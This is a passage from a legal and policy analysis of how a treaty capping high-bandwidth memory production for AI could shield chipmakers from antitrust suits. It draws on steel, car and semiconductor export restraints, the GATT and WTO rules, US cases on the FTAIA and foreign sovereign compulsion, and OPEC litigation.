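The D.C. Circuit cancelled the declaration about antitrust law because Consumers Union had abandoned the claim, and it took no position on whether the steelmakers had broken the Sherman Act. Gesell's remarks therefore serve as a warning but have no force as precedent. The appeals court did agree that the officials had acted lawfully. It reasoned that nothing in the letters was enforceable and that the President had only told an industry what he would tolerate. When Japanese producers exceeded their limit in 1969, customs officers let the extra steel in, and the producers lowered the next year's limit to compensate. Judge Leventhal dissented, warning that this reasoning would let the President make similar arrangements with every industry, domestic or foreign.

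The officials prevailed because, if the steel limits were voluntary, the President had not usurped Congress's power to regulate imports. But voluntary limits would have hurt the steelmakers' own defence, since they could hardly claim that anyone had forced them to comply. An HBM maker that answered an American request with a letter of intent would have the same problem. It could not count on officials to help either, since the Justice Department told Gesell that nobody had promised the steelmakers immunity.

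Congress gave the steelmakers retroactive immunity in January 1975. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary limitations on exports of steel to United States* (1975) frees companies from damages and penalties, under federal antitrust law and similar state laws, for negotiating or carrying out the steel limits. The immunity covers only arrangements that the Secretary of State or a delegate had requested and that ended by 1 January 1975, two days before the law took effect. By then the steelmakers had limited their exports for six years without statutory protection. Chipmakers could ask for the same treatment, but they would risk treble damages if Congress did not grant it.

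### The advice on Japanese cars

Antitrust advice to the Reagan administration changed the form of Japan's limits on car exports. In March 1981, before the limits began, Attorney General William French Smith warned that private lawsuits would threaten any limit unless Japanese law backed it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US says any auto curb by Japan needs legal grit* (1981). Japan's government had just said it did not plan to use legal powers, and its trade minister hoped the carmakers would limit exports voluntarily.

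By May the Japanese had a different plan, which their ambassador described to Smith in a letter. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) would send each carmaker a written directive limiting how many cars it could ship to the United States, and would collect reports to check compliance. If a company seemed likely to exceed its limit, Japan would require export licences and refuse them for any further cars. Smith replied the same day that obeying these directives "would properly be viewed as having been compelled by the Japanese government" and would not violate American antitrust law. *Restricting the Supply of Japanese Automobiles* (Matsushita and Repeta, 1982) reprints both letters.

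The limit for the first year was 1.68 million cars, about 8 per cent fewer than Japan had exported in 1980. MITI divided 99 per cent of the total according to each company's exports in the previous two years, giving more weight to 1980. According to press reports, it gave the last 1 per cent to Isuzu, whose largest shareholder was General Motors. Toyota and Nissan complained about their shares, but they did not have to negotiate them with each other. The scheme was therefore much closer than the steel letters were to design C, in which a government sets each producer's quota.

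Smith's opinion did not bind private plaintiffs. The lawyers Matsushita and Repeta thought that American dealers of Japanese cars had the best grounds to sue, because the limits left them with fewer cars. They also found no Japanese statute that expressly authorised written directives of this kind. Even so, they considered it "unimaginable" that an American court would deny the carmakers immunity, since the Japanese government had set every company's share and publicly promised to enforce it. They gave less weight to the carmakers' angry protests, which they assumed the companies had planned. A court should be similarly wary of chipmakers' loud complaints about a cap.

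### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

When Japan restrained its memory chip exports a few years later, it was much harder to tell what the government had required and what the companies had chosen. The dispute began when prices collapsed. Demand for computers slowed in 1985, and the price of a 256-kilobit DRAM chip fell from $31 in early 1984 to $3 by mid-1985, according to Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1994). Intel and most other American producers stopped making DRAM, leaving Micron and Texas Instruments as the only American producers still selling it on the open market. Micron accused Japanese producers of dumping, which in this dispute meant selling chips abroad for less than they cost to make, and the Department of Commerce opened a wider case of its own.

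The two governments formally concluded a five-year agreement on 2 September 1986. Its terms appear in GATT's *Japan* (1988), the report of a panel of trade experts that examined the agreement. The United States suspended its dumping cases against DRAM and EPROMs, another type of memory chip. Japan promised to monitor the costs and prices of chips its companies exported to the United States, and to prevent sales there below each company's "fair value", a figure based on its own costs. Japan would also monitor exports to other countries. A separate part of the deal aimed to raise foreign companies' share of the Japanese market to 20 per cent within five years.

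The price floor thus varied from company to company. Economists have criticised it for ignoring that production costs fall as chipmakers gain experience. Suppose a new chip costs $3 to make in its first year and $1 in its second, because the factory wastes fewer wafers. A company that sells equal numbers in both years at $2.20 loses 80 cents a chip in the first year and gains $1.20 a chip in the second, so it makes a profit overall. A floor based on current costs would still forbid the first year's price. The economist Kenneth Flamm argued that much of the supposed dumping was ordinary pricing of this kind, according to *Flawed Policy*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of his book on the dispute.

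The agreement covered sales to other countries because high prices in the United States alone would have put American computer makers at a disadvantage to foreign competitors who could still buy cheap chips. MITI monitored exports to sixteen markets, which together took 97 per cent of Japan's chip exports, and required companies to report their prices and costs. In January 1987 it lowered the value above which a shipment needed an export licence from ¥1 million to ¥50,000. Applications almost doubled, and some took months to process.

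MITI also tried to reduce production. Every quarter it published a forecast of supply and demand, which it discussed with a committee that included the manufacturers. It pressed companies to keep their output close to the forecast. The GATT panel was deciding whether Japan had unlawfully restricted exports, and Japan assured the panel that the forecasts were not binding and that it never allocated production among companies. But in April 1987 Japan had written of "recently-ordered production cut-backs" in a paper for the American government, which wanted proof that Japan was enforcing the agreement.

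| Subject | What the Japanese government did | What it left to the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Asked companies not to export below their own costs; required price reports, with up to six months in prison for false ones | What to charge; a company that sold below cost broke no law |
| Exports | Required a licence for almost every shipment and delayed some licences | How much to sell, and to whom |
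| Production | Published forecasts and urged companies to follow them | How much each company made |

The American government calculated that at the end of February 1987 Japanese DRAM was selling in other countries at an average of 59.4 per cent of fair value. On 17 April President Reagan imposed 100 per cent tariffs on certain Japanese goods, citing both the low chip prices and American producers' poor sales in Japan.

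### Prices, profits and the missing antitrust case

Prices rose, though it is hard to say how much of the rise the agreement caused. Singapore complained to the GATT panel that DRAM prices had gone from $1.80 before the agreement to $2.70 or more. Hong Kong reported increases of 20 to 50 per cent for 256-kilobit chips in the year to July 1987. Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* reported that prices overall had more than doubled in little over a year, and quoted Flamm's estimate that this added over $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer. The panel found some evidence that export prices had risen but noted that exchange rates and growing demand for computers had also affected them.

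A severe shortage of DRAM followed in 1988. Flamm concluded that companies had held back production and investment in 1987, first under MITI's guidance and then, from about the end of that year, as a private arrangement among themselves, which left them with too little capacity when demand revived. Demand was also unusually strong, so the shortage alone does not prove him right. A defence of the agreement in Tech Monitor argued that a price floor has no effect once the market price is well above it, and that abandoning the agreement would not have produced a single extra chip. This is right about the floor, but the earlier cuts could still have limited capacity in 1988, even if nobody was restraining the companies by then.

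The agreement mainly benefited the companies it was meant to restrain. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) found that the floor guaranteed memory producers unusually high profits, and that about 90 per cent of those producers were Japanese. The floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers also gained an advantage over foreign competitors. According to Irwin, American computer makers persuaded their government to drop the dumping provisions in 1991. Nvidia and other buyers of HBM might campaign against a cap for the same reason.

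No American court appears to have ruled on whether the production cuts violated the Sherman Act. The American government had asked for the restraint, so it was unlikely to prosecute. In earlier talks with Japan, in 1982, American negotiators had settled for collecting figures on the volume of chip shipments and left out prices, because the Justice Department believed that collecting prices might break the law against price fixing. In the same period, American investigators looked into cuts in Japanese chip exports, which the Japanese industry openly attributed to MITI's guidance, but nothing came of the inquiry.

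The absence of a ruling should not reassure chipmakers much. Japan told the panel that monitoring "helped to stamp out suspicion among companies that others were cheating". The DRAM cartel later exchanged sales figures for the same purpose. In 1987 the companies could have argued that they were following MITI's instructions. If Flamm is right that they later continued the restraint themselves, they could not have made that argument for the later period. A government programme could turn into a cartel in the same way if a treaty on AI chips only encouraged producers to limit output.

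### Why the GATT panel ruled against Japan

The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, brought the challenge. Its computer makers had to pay the higher prices. Article XI of the GATT forbids governments from restricting exports through quotas, licences or "other measures", but allows export taxes. Japan replied that it had not restricted exports, because its requests were not binding and the companies had acted in their own interest.

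The panel ruled against Japan in 1988. It accepted that some government requests are too weak to count as restrictions. For a request to count, companies must have sufficient incentives to comply, and the restriction must depend essentially on what the government does. The panel found that both conditions were met. The companies knew that Japan had made a promise to the United States and that MITI could identify anyone who sold below cost. Yet some of them had kept selling cheaply until MITI tightened its controls, which suggested that they would not have stopped by themselves. The panel concluded that this system differed from formal export control in "form rather than substance". It also found that delaying licences for up to three months was an unlawful restriction.

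GATT members adopted the ruling in May 1988. Australia then suggested that such international arrangements, made without its consent, could breach its trade practices law (SUNS, 1988). In March 1989 Japan announced that it would collect export prices only after the chips had left the country (Raghavan, 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*).

Japanese carmakers were fairly safe from antitrust claims because their government had made the export limits compulsory, but a compulsory export limit is the clearest kind of breach of Article XI. Japan's chip guidance was voluntary, which weakened the companies' antitrust defence, and the trade ruling still went against Japan. A government that wants to protect its chipmakers from antitrust claims should make their quotas binding and deal with the trade problem separately.

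### Trade law and a cap on chips

Article XI, now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), covers restrictions on exports, not production, so a cap that applied equally to chips for domestic and foreign buyers might comply. South Korea could argue that a limit on SK Hynix and Samsung did not discriminate against anyone. A country that imported Korean HBM could answer that most of it goes abroad, and that the 1988 panel had treated production guidance as part of an unlawful export restriction. South Korea's argument would be stronger if its own AI companies faced the same shortage as everyone else, and much weaker if the government reserved chips for them or set a separate quota for exports.

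WTO members have also agreed since 1995 not to seek voluntary export restraints or encourage companies to adopt them privately. The rule targets governments that protect an industry from imports, which is not the purpose of a safety cap, but it still makes the informal method used for steel and cars a poor model.

A government could rely on the security exception in Article XXI, which lets it take action it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The exception applies only in certain circumstances, such as trade that supplies armed forces, or a war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether it qualifies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine held that it could examine whether an emergency existed, and in 2022 other panels rejected the American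 claim that worldwide overproduction of steel was such an emergency.

Controls that keep chips from a hostile military fit this exception fairly well. In 1987 Japan was also screening chip exports to keep them from Communist countries, and the Europeans did not ask the panel to examine that. A limit on everyone's chips, including those for allied hospitals and universities, fits less well. Governments would have to show that advanced AI had already caused an international emergency, not just that it might. Their case would be much stronger if the United Nations Security Council had ordered the cap, because Article XXI separately protects action under the UN Charter to maintain peace. They could also cite the general exception for measures necessary to protect human life, but they would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

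The safest solution is a waiver, which WTO members can grant by a three-quarters vote but normally grant by consensus. They granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, under which participating countries refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. Private companies such as Nvidia generally cannot enforce WTO rules in American courts, so the main risk without a waiver would be retaliation by other governments.

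### Treaties that have set quotas

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota to support the price of coffee. The United States, the largest importer, ratified it in 1963, but Congress did not pass the law to enforce it until 1965. That law let the President restrict coffee from countries outside the agreement and turn away member countries' shipments that lacked a certificate of origin. American coffee companies did not have to agree on anything among themselves, because the quotas restrained exporting countries and American customs officers helped enforce them. The system collapsed in 1989 when the members could not agree on new quotas. The GATT has an exception for commodity agreements like this one, but governments designed it for raw materials, so chips would be unlikely to qualify.

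The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a closer model for a chip cap. It limits how much of certain ozone-destroying chemicals each country may produce. Congress implemented it through the Clean Air Act, under which the Environmental Protection Agency issues allowances to companies. The treaty sets the national total and an American regulator sets each producer's limit, as in design D. The members meet regularly to adjust the rules. When an environmental group tried to enforce some of their later decisions in the United States, a federal appeals court held in 2006 that the decisions were political commitments, not law a court could apply. A chip treaty that let a council change the totals every year would face the same problem unless Congress had told the regulator what to do with each new figure.

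Sometimes a treaty cannot work without cooperation between companies. After the oil crisis of 1973, industrial countries agreed to share oil in an emergency, which required oil companies to coordinate their deliveries. The companies' antitrust immunity comes from a U.S. statute, not from the international agreement. Chipmakers should need to cooperate much less to keep within their quotas.

### What design D would need

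Suppose again that a treaty allots 45 units of HBM to South Korea and 15 to the United States. To protect producers from antitrust liability, the treaty and each country's own law would need different provisions. The wording in the table is only illustrative.

| Subject | Treaty text | Each member's own law |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Members must set a binding limit for every producer on their territory | Officials set the limits; producers may not negotiate shares |
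| New totals | A council may change national totals, with notice | The regulator must adjust quotas when the council changes the total, within bounds set by the legislature |
| Antitrust | Members must not penalise a producer for obeying any member's quota | Immunity covers foreign quotas as well as domestic ones, and private suits as well as prosecutions |
| Data | Producers report to governments and inspectors, not to each other | Officials keep each company's figures confidential |
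| Trade | Members give up trade claims against each other's quotas and jointly seek a WTO waiver | Customs officers refuse chips without a certificate showing that they fall within a quota |
| Withdrawal | A member must give notice before leaving | Producers stay protected for what they did while the quota was in force |

The antitrust clause matters most to foreign producers. An American statute that protected only companies under American quotas would cover Micron but leave SK Hynix and Samsung to rely on whatever defence an American court might allow for obeying South Korean law. If Congress named the treaty's quotas in the statute, it would protect those two companies as well. Treaty members would also need to promise each other equivalent protection, since Micron could otherwise face claims abroad for obeying an American limit.

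The President might be able to join such a scheme without a treaty if Congress had authorised it in advance. In May 1956 Japan agreed to limit its textile exports to the United States, and within two weeks Congress passed a law letting the President negotiate such limits and enforce them at the border. The governments announced the quotas the following January. A chip statute could similarly authorise the President to negotiate national totals and direct the Secretary of Commerce to turn the American share into quotas. The statute would need a majority in both houses, rather than the two-thirds of the Senate needed for a treaty, although opponents in the Senate could still require sixty votes to end debate. The President's power would be at its strongest because the executive agreement would carry out the will of Congress.

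The treaty would also have to specify whether quotas are assigned by the factory's location or the company's nationality. Micron is American but makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. If quotas were assigned by nationality, the United States would be regulating plants on other countries' territory, and Micron might receive conflicting orders. Assigning them by location would avoid this, but it would make Taiwan's participation indispensable, because both Micron's memory and TSMC's processors are made there. Most governments, including the American one, do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China would object to its signing the treaty as one. Taiwan belongs to the WTO as a "separate customs territory", and a chip treaty could admit it on similar terms. Otherwise the members would need a parallel agreement requiring Taiwan to set binding quotas under its own law.

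## Foreign chipmakers in US courts

If South Korea ordered SK Hynix and Samsung to make less HBM, American buyers could still sue both companies under the Sherman Act. The companies could argue that American law does not reach the sales in dispute, or that they only did what their own government required. The first defense works well for chips that foreign customers buy and use abroad, but often fails for chips that end up in the United States. The second succeeded in the leading modern case, which involved Chinese vitamin C exporters. The exporters needed more than fifteen years to win, and for part of that time they faced a judgment of about $147 million.

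Under *Fisher v. Berkeley*, the rent-control case, the suit would be weak if a ministry had set each company's quota on its own. A well-advised buyer would therefore allege that the companies had agreed on the quotas before the ministry issued its order, or had agreed on something the order did not require.

### Which foreign sales American law covers

The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 (FTAIA) leaves imports fully subject to the Sherman Act. It excludes other foreign commerce unless the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on commerce inside the United States, on imports or on American exporters, and that effect gives rise to the claim.

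The Supreme Court decided *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004) on the second condition. Vitamin makers had allegedly fixed prices around the world, and distributors in Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama sued in Washington over vitamins delivered outside the United States. Breyer (2004), writing for the Court, assumed that the higher prices abroad were independent of the higher prices in America. On that assumption, the foreign distributors could not sue, although buyers in the United States could.

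The Court saw no good reason for American law to replace Canada's or Japan's decisions about how to protect their own customers. Germany, Canada and Japan had filed briefs objecting to the suit. Some of the foreign governments warned that the threat of American treble damages would discourage cartel members from confessing to their authorities in return for amnesty.

After *Empagran*, buyers could still argue that the foreign and American prices were linked. Centerprise, a British computer maker, made this argument against Micron, Samsung and other members of the DRAM cartel. Memory chips are easy to ship, so if DRAM had stayed cheap in America, traders could have bought it there and resold it in Britain. Centerprise argued that the cartel therefore could not have overcharged British buyers without also fixing the American price.

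The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2008. It accepted that high American prices might have been necessary to sustain high prices elsewhere, but held that the American effect had to be the direct cause of the buyer's loss. The court attributed Centerprise's loss to the worldwide conspiracy itself. It also noted that Centerprise had acknowledged it could sue in Britain. Judge Noonan agreed with the result but wrote, "Location, not logic, keeps Centerprise's claim out of court." He thought the talk of causes disguised a simple policy that each country protects its own consumers.

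This rule could save a Korean chipmaker billions of dollars. If a cut in output cost HBM buyers $10 billion worldwide, and $4 billion of that fell on purchases covered by American law, treble damages would be $12 billion instead of $30 billion.

### Chips that arrive inside other products

It is harder to say which purchases American law covers when a chip crosses several borders before it reaches its user. An HBM stack made in South Korea may go to Taiwan, where TSMC joins it to a processor, and then to a server factory in a third country. The same problem arose with liquid crystal display (LCD) panels, because most of them entered the United States inside computers and phones.

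Six Taiwanese and Korean manufacturers agreed on target prices at meetings in Taiwan between 2001 and 2006. In the criminal case that followed, a jury convicted the Taiwanese company AU Optronics, its American subsidiary and two executives. The judge fined the parent company $500 million and sentenced each executive to three years in prison.

In *United States v. Hui Hsiung* (McKeown, 2014), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions on two grounds. First, the cartel had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of panels directly into the United States, which was import trade. Second, it had sold panels abroad for use in finished products, and by one estimate $23.5 billion worth of these reached America. The court considered the effect of these foreign sales on the United States direct because a panel made up 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of a monitor and 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of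 a notebook computer. Manufacturers had also negotiated panel prices with American companies, and one Dell factory in Malaysia made products only for the American market.

The court applied the per se rule to AU Optronics, rejecting its argument that a price agreement made abroad should be judged under the more lenient rule of reason. It also confirmed that a judge may base a fine on the whole cartel's gains, without subtracting fines other members have paid.

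Motorola, a phone maker, then failed to recover damages for most of its losses from the same cartel (Posner, 2014, *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corporation*). It could sue over the 1 per cent of the panels that it had bought in the United States. Its foreign subsidiaries had bought the rest. They put 42 per cent of all the panels into phones that they shipped to Motorola in America, and 57 per cent into phones that they sold abroad.

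The last group had no connection with American commerce. Posner assumed that the 42 per cent did affect it directly, but still ruled against Motorola. The subsidiaries had paid the inflated price, so the loss was theirs, and they would have to seek compensation under foreign law. Motorola was only an indirect purchaser, and federal law does not allow indirect purchasers to recover damages.

Posner also doubted that Motorola had lost much. In one of the opinion's examples, a cartel raises the price of a $10 panel to $12. The American price of the phone might then rise from $150 to $152, or 1.33 per cent, and competitors might well match the increase. HBM is a much more expensive component. If an accelerator sold for $30,000 and contained $6,000 worth of HBM, a 50 per cent rise in the price of HBM would add $3,000, or 10 per cent, to the accelerator's price if its maker passed on the full increase.

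The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Ninth Circuit was deciding whether the government could prosecute, and Posner accepted that it could. But the CPI Antitrust Chronicle (2015) criticised the combined effect of the two rules in *Motorola*. The foreign subsidiary cannot sue because it is foreign, and the American parent cannot sue because it is an indirect purchaser. This leaves nobody to claim federal damages, which weakens the deterrent. The Supreme Court refused to hear Motorola's appeal in June 2015, according to SCOTUSblog's *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics* (2015).

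A January 2026 Ninth Circuit decision may offer a way round the problem. NHK Spring, a Japanese company, had pleaded guilty to fixing the price of suspension assemblies, which hold a hard drive's recording head over the disk. Seagate's companies in Thailand and Singapore bought these parts abroad, and about a third of them later entered the United States inside finished drives. The court held that this did not make the parts imports. But Seagate's American company had negotiated the prices in the United States, and there was evidence that the foreign companies had to pay those prices. The inflated American price might therefore have caused the foreign losses directly. Seagate could cite contracts to show this link, while Centerprise had relied on the general behaviour of the world market.

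The appeals court returned the case to the trial judge to examine the evidence. Its opinion appears in the *Appendix* (2026) to NHK Spring's Supreme Court petition. In the petition, NHK Spring (2026) argues that the Ninth Circuit has departed from *Motorola*. On 5 October the Supreme Court asked the Solicitor General for the government's views, according to the docket for *NHK Spring Co., Ltd., et al. v. Seagate Technology LLC* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026).

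| Where the HBM goes | Does the Sherman Act apply? | Who could claim federal damages? |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to a buyer in the United States | Yes, as import trade | The buyer |
| Into accelerators abroad, which then enter the United States | Yes, if the effect on American commerce is direct, substantial and foreseeable | Possibly nobody under *Motorola*; under *Seagate*, a foreign affiliate bound by a price set in America |
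| Into servers that customers buy and use abroad | Usually not | Normally nobody, unless *Seagate*'s reasoning applies |

Nvidia is headquartered in California, so it could sue within the Ninth Circuit. If its California staff negotiated the price of HBM and a foreign affiliate took delivery in Taiwan, Nvidia would try to rely on Seagate. Korean chipmakers should therefore expect American law to reach a large part of their HBM sales, and should not count on foreign delivery alone to protect them.

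### The defence that a foreign government required it

Foreign sovereign compulsion is a defence for conduct that a foreign government required on its own territory. The leading case is *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970). Interamerican wanted Venezuelan crude oil for a refinery in New Jersey and accused several oil companies of jointly refusing to supply it. The companies replied that Venezuelan officials had forbidden them to sell to Interamerican. A federal court in Delaware accepted this as a complete defence, reasoning that when a government compels a trade practice, "acts of business become effectively acts of the sovereign".

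The government must have given an order, not merely permission or encouragement. In 1962 a federal court in New York ruled against members of the Swiss watch industry who had agreed to hold back the growth of American watchmaking. The Swiss government had approved of their arrangements, but Swiss law did not require them.

The order must also require the particular conduct in dispute. During the Second World War, Canada appointed a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide to buy vanadium, a metal used in steel, for Canadian industry. A competitor complained that the subsidiary had shut it out of the market. In *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), the Supreme Court refused to excuse the company, because no Canadian official had told it to exclude anyone. Similarly, a Korean order to cut output would not excuse a price agreement between SK Hynix and Samsung.

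The Justice Department and the FTC recognise compulsion by a foreign government as a defence in their 2017 guidelines on international enforcement, but only if refusing to comply would have brought severe penalties. The foreign government must have been acting as a regulator rather than a trader, and the company must have been able to comply entirely within that government's territory. An order from South Korea could not excuse an output cut at Samsung's plant in Texas, for instance, or a meeting about prices in California.

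Chipmakers that had asked for the order would also have a harder time defending themselves. In *Interamerican*, the court noted that the oil companies had not procured the ban. Courts have disagreed about whether the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which shields lobbying from antitrust liability, covers lobbying of foreign governments. Buyers who sued would search the chipmakers' computers for drafts of the order as evidence of their involvement.

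The Supreme Court has never decided whether compulsion by a foreign government is a defence to antitrust liability. It could have done so in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), after Japan's government said it had directed Japanese television makers to set minimum export prices. The Court left the question open and ruled for the manufacturers mainly because the larger conspiracy they were accused of made no economic sense.

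TSMC could probably use the defence too, because American laws that refer to foreign governments also apply to Taiwan's under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979.

### Act of state and sovereign immunity

The act of state doctrine stops American courts from ruling that a foreign government's official acts on its own territory are invalid. It would help a chipmaker if a customer claimed that South Korea's quota order was itself unlawful.

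Most customers would avoid claiming that the Korean order was invalid. In *Kirkpatrick v. Environmental Tectonics* (1990), a company accused its competitor of winning a Nigerian military contract by bribery. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed, although it might embarrass Nigeria, because the court did not have to decide whether the contract was valid. An American buyer of HBM could likewise accept that the order was valid and argue that the companies went further than it required.

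The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 extends a foreign government's immunity to a company only if the government directly owns most of its shares. This excludes Samsung and SK Hynix, which are private companies, and TSMC, in which Taiwan's government owns only about 6 per cent. Even a majority-owned company can lose immunity for commercial activity, which includes selling chips for any purpose. South Korea would probably remain immune if it were sued over production quotas, since only a government can make them legally binding.

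### Comity after *Hartford Fire*

A court exercises comity when it declines to apply its own law out of respect for another country's law or interests. In the 1970s several appeals courts decided this by weighing many factors, including the companies' nationality, where the harm occurred and how far the two countries' policies conflicted.

The Supreme Court greatly narrowed this approach in *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993). American states had accused London reinsurers, which sell insurance to other insurers, of conspiring to restrict coverage in the United States, including coverage for pollution. The reinsurers replied that their conduct was lawful under the system Parliament had set up to regulate the London market. The Court held, by five votes to four, that there was no true conflict between the two countries' laws, because Britain allowed the conduct but did not require it, so the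 reinsurers could have obeyed both.

A foreign chipmaker needs to show that it could not have obeyed both its own government and American law. Proving that its government approved of a production agreement does little to help. If a Korean order capped SK Hynix at 20 units and American law somehow required 25, no level of output would be lawful in both countries. If the Korean government only urged restraint, SK Hynix could make 25 units without breaking Korean law.

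Breyer later made comity central to *Empagran*, but he used it to interpret the FTAIA. The Court declined to make judges compare the two countries' laws in every case about independent foreign harm, because it considered that approach "too complex to prove workable". Judges still make the comparison when American buyers sue over sales the FTAIA covers, as in the vitamin C litigation.

### The vitamin C case

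American buyers of vitamin C sued four Chinese manufacturers in 2005, alleging that they had agreed to raise prices and restrict exports. The companies had met through a chamber of commerce for medicine exporters. They did not seriously deny coordinating, but said the Chinese government had required it.

China's Ministry of Commerce supported the Chinese manufacturers in the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Chinese Pharmaceutical Companies* (2021). The ministry said the chamber acted under its supervision. Manufacturers had to agree on export prices and volumes, and the chamber then checked and stamped each contract. Customs officers were supposed to stop shipments whose contracts lacked the stamp.

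The buyers had strong evidence against this account. China had told the WTO that it had stopped administering vitamin C exports, and the chamber had described the manufacturers' restraint on its website as voluntary and free of government intervention. The trial court was not convinced that Chinese law had compelled the agreement, and let the case go to a jury.

Three of the manufacturers settled. The fourth, Hebei Welcome, went to trial with its parent company in 2013 and lost. The jury found damages of about $54 million. The judge tripled that amount, subtracted the settlements, and ordered the two companies to pay about $147 million and commit no further violations.

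In 2016 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, overturned the judgment. It held that when a foreign government appears in an American court and reasonably explains its own law, the court must accept that explanation. It therefore concluded that Chinese law had required the agreement and that the case should be dismissed on grounds of comity.

The Second Circuit had treated the ministry's statement as conclusive and so, as Cleary Gottlieb noted, had ignored the contradictory statement to the WTO. In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard. Justice Ginsburg wrote that a court must give a foreign government's account "respectful consideration" but is not bound by it, as summarised in Willamette Law Online's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical* (2018). Judges should consider how clear, thorough and well supported the statement is,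 why the government made it, how transparent the country's legal system is, what authority the official who made it has, and whether it agrees with the government's past statements. Conventus Law (2018) warned companies that they might no longer be able to use government compulsion as a conclusive defence.

The case returned to the Second Circuit, which dismissed it again in August 2021 by two votes to one, so Hebei Welcome and its parent did not have to pay the judgment. This time the majority examined the Chinese rules for itself and concluded that they had required the manufacturers to fix prices, so the manufacturers could not have obeyed both countries' laws. It also weighed other factors, including the companies' Chinese nationality, the location of their conduct in China, and the likely harm to foreign relations.

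Most chipmakers would not need a ruling this broad. China had allegedly ordered competitors to agree on prices and volumes but left the figures to them, which is close to design B, and the Second Circuit still excused them. A South Korean order that gave SK Hynix and Samsung their exact quotas would be a much easier case.

But the dismissal is a weak precedent for anyone planning a cap. One of the three judges dissented, and courts outside the Second Circuit need not follow it, including those in California, where Nvidia would be more likely to sue. The defendants also spent years appealing a judgment that clearer Chinese rules might have prevented.

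### Why suits against OPEC failed

American buyers have repeatedly failed to stop OPEC's production limits through antitrust law. In 1978 a union, the International Association of Machinists, sued OPEC and its member states over the price of oil. The trial court held that the states were immune because controlling a country's natural resources is a governmental activity. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 1981 but relied on the act of state doctrine, reasoning that courts should not interfere in a sensitive area of foreign policy.

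In 2003 another suit failed because the buyer, an Alabama petrol station, could not lawfully deliver its complaint to OPEC. OPEC has its headquarters in Austria, and Austrian law required its consent to delivery.

The later case of *Spectrum Stores v. Citgo* (2011) is more useful to chipmakers because the defendants were companies. American petrol retailers accused Citgo, Saudi Aramco and other oil companies of carrying out OPEC's production limits. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the claims, holding that the suit would require judges to condemn foreign governments' decisions about their own oil, which was a matter for the President and Congress.

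SK Hynix and Samsung could make a similar argument if a treaty assigned South Korea 45 units of HBM and the government divided them between the two companies. But many of the oil companies belonged to the governments that had set the limits. International law also gives states special authority over natural resources such as oil in the ground. A judge might consider memory chips an ordinary manufactured product and be less willing to dismiss the case.

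Members of Congress have tried to change the law for oil through the No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels Act (NOPEC). It would make it illegal for foreign states to act together to limit oil or gas production or fix prices, if this affected the American market. It would remove sovereign immunity and the act of state defence in such cases, but only the Attorney General could sue. In 2007 the House passed one version by 345 votes to 72 and the Senate passed another by 70 to 23. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a version by 17 to 4 in 2022, and senators introduced it again in 2023, but none of these bills became law.

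NOPEC would not cover chips. If Congress passed a similar law for semiconductors, governments that coordinated their quotas under design D could face suits from the Justice Department, though not from Nvidia. The United States would have no reason to pass such a law if it had joined the treaty, but it might use one to challenge the cap if it had stayed out.

### The kind of order that protects best

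The safest order would be a published South Korean regulation limiting SK Hynix to 25 units of HBM a year and Samsung to 20, with heavy fines for exceeding the limit. Each company could then show the court exactly what it had to do and the penalty for refusing. An order to "reduce output in consultation with the industry" would let the companies choose the figures, and buyers would argue that the companies had done so freely.

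The government should enforce the order visibly. If SK Hynix made 28 units in a year when its limit was 25 and nobody fined it, buyers would argue that the limit had never been binding. Officials should also record how they calculated the quotas, to help rebut any claim that the companies had written the order themselves.

Finally, the government should confirm all this to the American court early, through a ministry with clear authority over the order. In 1981, Attorney General Smith accepted a letter from Japan's ambassador as assurance about car exports, but a judge ruling after 2018 would want to see the regulation itself. Support from the American government would also help, especially if the United States had joined the same treaty.

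South Korea's ministry would have to describe the order in the same way to the American court and to the WTO. China gave two different accounts of its vitamin C rules, which damaged its companies' defence, and American trade officials later used the Chinese ministry's court statement against China in a WTO dispute over raw materials. South Korea could more safely give the same account to both if it capped all production instead of exports alone.

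## The law in the EU, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China

A quota has to protect SK Hynix from antitrust liability in South Korea and wherever else it sells chips, as well as in the United States. In the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, a chipmaker should be safe if a statute lets officials set its quota and the officials set it themselves. The same is probably true in China, although enforcement there is harder to predict. The five jurisdictions differ more in how they treat producers that jointly limit output at a ministry's request.

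### The EU's defence for companies that had no choice

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, and lists limits on production as an example. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking this rule, and it fined the DRAM makers in 2010.

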